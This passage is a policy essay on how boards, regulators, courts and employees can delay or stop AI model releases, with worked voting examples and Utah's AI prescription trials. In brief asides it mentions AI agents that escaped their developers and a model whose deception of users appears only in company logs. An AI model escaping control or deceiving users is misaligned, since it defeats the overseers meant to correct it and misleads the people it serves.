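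A model can stay on the market while the Commission investigates. To require safety measures after an evaluation, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to prove that a disaster is coming. A company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision.

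The Commission has made little public use of these powers so far. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It has not publicly ordered anyone to withdraw a model.

In the United States, Congress is considering several bills, and Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording of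 that provision was "not precise enough" and would change.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. But developers would not have to pass the tests, so a company could comply, get bad results and still deploy its system.

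An example with invented numbers shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 60 but might cause a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000. If the probability of catastrophe is 6%, the expected harm is also 60, so overseers should refuse the system at any higher probability. A court that blocks the system only if catastrophe is more likely than not would let it go ahead at probabilities between 6% and 50%, even though its expected harm exceeds its benefit.

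If *B* is the benefit, *L* the harm of a catastrophe and *s* the probability the court requires, the law lets through harmful launches whenever

*B*/*L* < *p* < *s*.

The range grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. With a harm of 10,000, overseers should refuse any system whose probability of catastrophe is above 0.6%, but the court would still wait for 50%. Putting the burden of proof on the company can cause the opposite mistake. If the company had to prove that the probability was below 1%, the law would block systems between 1% and 6% in the first example, although they would do more good than harm. The leaked draft might work better than this example suggests if judges accepted a much smaller chance of catastrophe as an imminent risk. But "imminent" would still be hard to apply to a model that might help someone build a weapon over the following year.

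Court review is valuable because officials could otherwise block a company they disliked for political reasons. A law could keep this protection without letting the launch continue during the case. For example, it could allow a regulator with reasonable grounds for concern to suspend a model for 30 days, after which the suspension would end unless a judge extended it. The government would still have to prove its case, but it could do so before millions of people had started using the model.

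### Lawsuits by the public

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

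To sue under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits may have standing in state court. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't gain standing simply by spending money to oppose something.

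The plaintiffs also have to show that developing these models is unlawful or unfair. The executives' warnings are awkward for the companies, but most came with the argument that careful developers make AI safer than it would otherwise be. A judge may hesitate to decide a whole industry's future under a general consumer law. Development continues unless the court grants an interim order.

A narrower suit would be more likely to succeed. If a company had publicly promised not to release a model above a certain risk level, plaintiffs could ask a court to enforce that promise for one release. The judge could then compare the company's test results with the promise, without having to decide whether advanced AI should exist.

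### Employees who raise an alarm

Employees usually can't halt a launch, but they can report dangers to people who have that power. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

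The law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that their report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. But a court may take years to decide, and the launch can continue in the meantime.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

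The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can share information for a good reason and still break a valid rule about trade secrets. A company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge this, the public would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Even without those facts, colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs may decide to say less to evaluators.

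SB 53 may not help much in such a case, because its list of protected recipients does not expressly include private evaluators like METR. A company can close this gap in its own rules by naming the outside assessors its staff may speak to and the information staff may share. The company should also require the board's safety committee to review any proposed dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect. Managers would then have to show the committee their evidence while the researcher still had a job and access to the relevant work.

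## A worked procedure for one AI release

An invented example can show how notice, defaults, emergency access and expiry work together. A developer has built an AI model that finds flaws in software and repairs them. On day 0, a Monday, its managers ask the board to let them release the model to all customers on day 10, because they expect a rival to launch a similar product on day 11. The board has nine directors and four rules:

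- A general release needs 14 days' notice, with the test results attached, and then the votes of five directors.
- In an emergency, management may give named users access for seven days without a vote.
- Emergency access then lapses unless five directors renew it for a week. A second renewal needs six votes and a third needs seven.
- Directors who are absent or abstain do not count as approving.

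Seven days is longer than the 72 hours suggested earlier for an emergency launch. The board can allow the extra time because the company knows every user by name and can cut off each one's access.

### The calendar under an approval rule

- **Day 0.** Management gives notice and hands over the test results. The chair replies that the earliest possible date is day 14.
- **Day 3.** Attackers are breaking into hospitals, so management gives emergency access to 30 hospital security teams.
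- **Day 10.** Five directors vote to renew the hospitals' access, two vote against and two are absent. The general release that management wanted today does not happen.
- **Day 11.** The rival launches, and some customers switch to it.
- **Day 13.** An outside assessor reports that a user who rephrases a request a few times can get the model to attack a system instead of repairing it.
- **Day 14.** The notice period ends. Four directors vote for the general release, three vote against and two abstain, so it fails by one vote.
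- **Day 17.** The hospitals' second renewal passes with exactly six votes.
- **Day 24.** The third renewal also gets six votes, but now it needs seven. The hospitals lose access.
- **Day 27.** The assessor confirms that the company has fixed the flaw. Seven directors approve the general release, and the hospitals get the model back along with everyone else.

The public gets the model 17 days later than management wanted. Only four of those days come from the notice rule, and management could have avoided them by writing to the board the previous Thursday.

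The lapse on day 24 protected nobody, because the hospitals were not misusing the model. Management caused it by making an all-or-nothing request on day 14. The notice period had ended by then, so five votes would have been enough for an ordinary permission covering only the hospitals. Rising thresholds give managers a reason to seek such a permission instead of relying on emergency renewals.

The board also needs a rule for day 27, because the repaired model is technically a new version. The original notice covers it in this case because the assessor has confirmed that the repair is the only change. If management had also added a new feature, another 14-day period would have begun.

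### The same votes under a disapproval rule

Now suppose the 14 days' notice still applies, but emergency access continues and the general release goes ahead unless five directors vote against them. The directors hold the same opinions and miss the same meetings as before.

| Day | Proposal | For, against, not voting | Approval rule | Disapproval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Renew hospital access | 5, 2, 2 | Continues | Continues |
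| 14 | General release | 4, 3, 2 | Refused | Goes ahead |
| 17 | Renew hospital access | 6, 2, 1 | Continues | No longer matters |
| 24 | Renew hospital access | 6, 2, 1 | Lapses | No longer matters |
| 27 | General release of the repaired model | 7, 1, 1 | Goes ahead | Public since day 14 |

The outcome changes on day 14. Three opponents are too few to stop the release, so the public has the flawed model for 13 days before the repair arrives. The two directors who abstained blocked the release under one rule and allowed it under the other. If all nine had voted, both rules would have given the same result, because at least five directors would have been in favour or at least five against.

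The example favours the approval rule because the model really was flawed. Suppose that the public loses 4 for each week without the model and that the flaw does harm of 2 for each day it is public. The approval rule then avoids harm of 26 and loses about 7 through the longer wait, a gain of about 19. But if the model is sound and the vote fails only because directors are away, a week's delay loses 4 for nothing. The approval rule is better when

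*p* × (*h* − *d*) > (1 − *p*) × *m*,

where *p* is the probability of a flaw, *h* the harm avoided, *d* the loss from waiting for the repair and *m* the average loss from needless delay. If the board always wastes a week on sound models, *p* must be above about 18%. If it appoints deputies and wastes a week only one time in four, *m* falls to 1 and the approval rule is worth having above about 5%. A board that wants the right to refuse should therefore make sure that it can also say yes on time.

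### A regulator with three examiners

A regulator can follow the same calendar if it has enough staff. For example, if examining one model takes 24 days of one examiner's work, an agency with three examiners can finish before day 14, because the ten working days before then give it 30 examiner-days.

If a second developer files on the same Monday, the agency needs 48. Under a disapproval rule, the second model goes on sale on day 14 with only a quarter of its review done. Under an approval rule, both reviews can be finished by day 21, but one developer has waited an extra week because of the other's filing. A filing fee that paid for more examiners would probably cost developers less than the wait.

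The right to see test results matters as much as the number of staff. If the developer withholds its results until day 8, the examiners have four working days left, which gives them 12 of the 24 person-days they need. The 14-day review period should therefore start only when the filing is complete, as review periods do in merger control.

An agency with a single head cannot require a larger majority for each renewal of emergency access, but it could require approval from a more senior official. A senior examiner could grant the first renewal and the head of the agency the second, while a third would need published reasons.

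Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside state rules for AI trials. Before the office signs anything, its *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a demonstration or test version of the product that officials can try to break, along with the company's own test cases. Reviewers with clinical and technical expertise read the full proposal. After launch, the company sends data and meets with the office every month.

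### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in Utah in which its AI prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that practising medicine normally requires a state licence, so the company needed an exemption. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It may not treat children, pregnant women or people with severe acne.

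The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describe three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
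| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks at least 10% each month, and every escalation or side effect | None stated |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If the state does nothing, Nolla stays at the stricter stage, so every step follows an approval rule.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample in the last stage, while the state and the company both describe a monthly one. A company and its overseers should be able to point to one public document that settles such questions.

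The stages make statistical sense. If the AI made a serious mistake in one case out of 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. After 500 patients, that chance would fall to 8%. The 95% target is harder to interpret because physicians also disagree with one another. In its guidance, the state asks companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside the rate between human reviewers. Having two physicians review every early case should make that comparison possible.

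#### What would tighten oversight again

Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Any of these events automatically stops the AI from prescribing without physician approval, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end the trial at any time and for any reason.

A slow decline is harder to catch. If the AI writes 300 prescriptions in a month and three are wrong, a random 10% sample will miss all three 73% of the time, so the physicians also depend on patients to report side effects. In its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the state asks companies for a plan to move back a stage if performance worsens. But the automatic triggers in the state's public guidance are all events, and they don't include a falling agreement rate.

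If agreement in the monthly sample drops below 95%, the first step should be to check a larger sample, perhaps 100 more cases within a week. With samples of 30, a good system that agrees with physicians 97% of the time would fall below 95% in 23% of months by chance. If agreement is still below 95% after the larger sample, the system should return to full review in stage two without a vote.

Utah has already tightened the rules of one trial. Since October 2025 it has had an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions from a list of almost 200 drugs. The AI could originally move to the second stage, with looser checks, after 250 prescriptions in total. That total could have included 240 prescriptions for allergy tablets and only 10 for blood thinners, and the checks would have loosened for both. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and two drugs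 have come off the list.

### Five ways around the procedure

Managers who lost the vote on day 14 could call the same release a "research preview" or a "security update". Such relabelling worked for presidents who denied that bombing was "hostilities". The board therefore defines a general release as use by anyone who isn't on the list of named users, and treats doubtful cases as covered. Nolla's contract with the state, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), exempts the company "solely as outlined" in its written proposal, and every party must sign any change. The company's medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 one day, but the company would need a signed change first. The emergency clause also needs to cap the number of named users, because a release to fifty thousand listed people would otherwise not count as general.

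*Splitting* would mean giving 30 hospitals access on day 3, 30 banks on day 10 and 30 power companies on day 17, each with a new seven-day period. The clause against splitting counts all users and days for one model together, and compares each update with the last version the board reviewed. A similar clause would have stopped the Reagan administration from treating each clash in the Persian Gulf as a new conflict. The clause doesn't help when managers spread a capability over several products, none of which is alarming alone, because only an assessor who sees all of them is likely to notice.

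The 14-day rule deals with *late notice* by delaying the release if managers are late in writing to the board. A clause that makes customer contracts depend on the board's approval stops managers from making binding promises about the model before they write to the board. The clause doesn't cover informal promises, so a chief executive can still put pressure on the board by announcing a release date on stage.

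If the board refuses to release a model, managers might let a business partner offer it, or run it inside the company and sell its output. This is *substitution*, which kept Trump's tariffs going under three laws. The board's refusal should cover the model, its later versions and any service that relies on it, whoever sells them. A refused model should be released only if it goes through the full procedure again. The refusal can't bind a company that the board doesn't control, or engineers who resign and build something similar.

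The remaining evasion is *pressure on the overseers*, and the safeguards against it are the weakest. Yoon sent soldiers to stop a vote, but pressure in a company can be gentler, as when OpenAI staff threatened to leave in 2023. The board can give each director a deputy, explain its rules to staff in advance, pay for its own adviser and bar management from removing or replacing directors while a vote is pending, but directors may still give in.

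Overseers without a vote are in a worse position. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board "serves in an advisory capacity". They also told members that such letters should come only from public meetings.

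The officials had a good factual argument, since the trial was still in its first stage six months after the parties had signed. But 79% of the experts had asked for a halt, and their request wasn't binding. That share would have been more than enough for the third renewal in the invented example. The board did gain influence afterwards through a working group that discusses new proposals with the state. The office that makes the decision must protect the public and also foster innovation, so it can expect pressure from both directions.

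### How current AI rules compare

The table uses the six design choices to compare the rules that apply to the most capable models. It includes a law that Illinois passed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The company framework in the table is OpenAI's April 2025 policy, which OpenAI is rewriting, together with its agreement with California.

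| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Model enters the EU market | New or substantially modified model reaches a third party | Much as in California | Similar to the other states | Dangerous abilities found in testing |
| **Notice** | Within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold | Public report by release day | Much as in California | Similar, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Internal review with no fixed period |
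| **If overseers do nothing** | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Chief executive decides |
| **Emergencies** | No wait to shorten | No wait to shorten | No wait to shorten | No wait to shorten | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky system |
| **Expiry** | None | None | None | None | None |
| **Power to stop** | Commission can restrict or recall a model | Fines | Fines | Audits, which are not a veto | Safety committee can halt a release |

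None of the four laws makes a developer wait for permission, so none needs an emergency exception and there is no permission to expire. Of the bodies in the table, only the Commission and OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model outright, and the committee is better placed to do so before launch.

Utah's trial has an entry in every row. The written proposal defines what the exemption covers, the state tests the product beforehand, and the trial can't start without signatures. A serious incident restores full review, permission ends after 12 months, and the state can stop the trial at will. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to request any extension at least 30 days before permission ends. The state could set these conditions because medicine already had an approval rule, so Nolla needed permission to do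 something otherwise illegal. Developers of general-purpose models are free to release them by default. Legislators who want a similar procedure for those models would first have to forbid some releases, which is a much bigger step than writing conditions for an exemption.

### Where the comparison with presidents breaks down

Managers have much less legal power than presidents, because they can't veto a board's decision and the board can dismiss them. An evasion that worked for a president because Congress couldn't override a veto should fail in a company whose directors are willing to vote.

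But managers have more control over information. A war is hard to hide because reporters, allied governments, soldiers' families and the enemy all learn about it. The evidence that a model deceives its users may exist only in the company's logs, and the staff who can read them work for the chief executive. Directors often have other jobs, and managers usually set their agenda and sometimes help to choose them. A board's legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the board never learns of a reason to do so. This is why the invented board starts its clock with the test results and has its own assessor.

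Rivals make another difference. If Congress refuses a war, another country will rarely fight the same war instead. If a board refuses a model, a competitor may release something similar a month later. Let *q* be the chance that a rival releases an equally harmful model anyway, and suppose for simplicity that two such models do no more harm or good than one. Refusing then prevents an expected net harm of

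(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *B*).

With the earlier figures, harm exceeds benefit by 40. If the rival's release is 75% likely, refusing still prevents a net harm of 10, so a reckless rival doesn't by itself justify the launch. Managers have to show that being second would cause a further loss of more than 10 to the people the board is supposed to protect. If two dangerous models do more damage than one, the formula underestimates the value of refusing.

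Jurisdiction limits regulators in a similar way. Utah can waive its own rules, but Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. A company that Utah turned away could still ask another state. If anyone can download a model's weights, the strictest state's rules protect its residents very little once another state allows publication.

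### When companies want to wait together

A 14-day delay does little damage to any company if its rivals wait too, but competitors who privately agree to wait may break the law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

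American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers have to show an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that even similar conduct is not enough without something that suggests an agreement. Companies may also ask the government for a law that would slow all of them.

If the companies had agreed to delay their releases, however, the agreement might have broken antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to postpone their models would have to explain why their case was different.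 They would face less legal risk if they shared test methods or warned one another about a newly discovered flaw, because neither requires anyone to hold back a product.

An antitrust exemption would remove the doubt but could also protect a cartel. Four companies allowed to discuss launch dates might use safety as an excuse not to compete. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

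The invented board can avoid the problem by deciding for itself. It may refuse a release on day 14 whatever its rival does, and publish its reasons. It should not call the rival to check the launch date that management cited on day 0, or offer to wait if the rival also waits. A regulator that receives notices from both companies could confirm that a competing launch is close without revealing the date. It could also enforce a statutory 14-day wait on every developer in its territory, so the developers would not need to agree on one.
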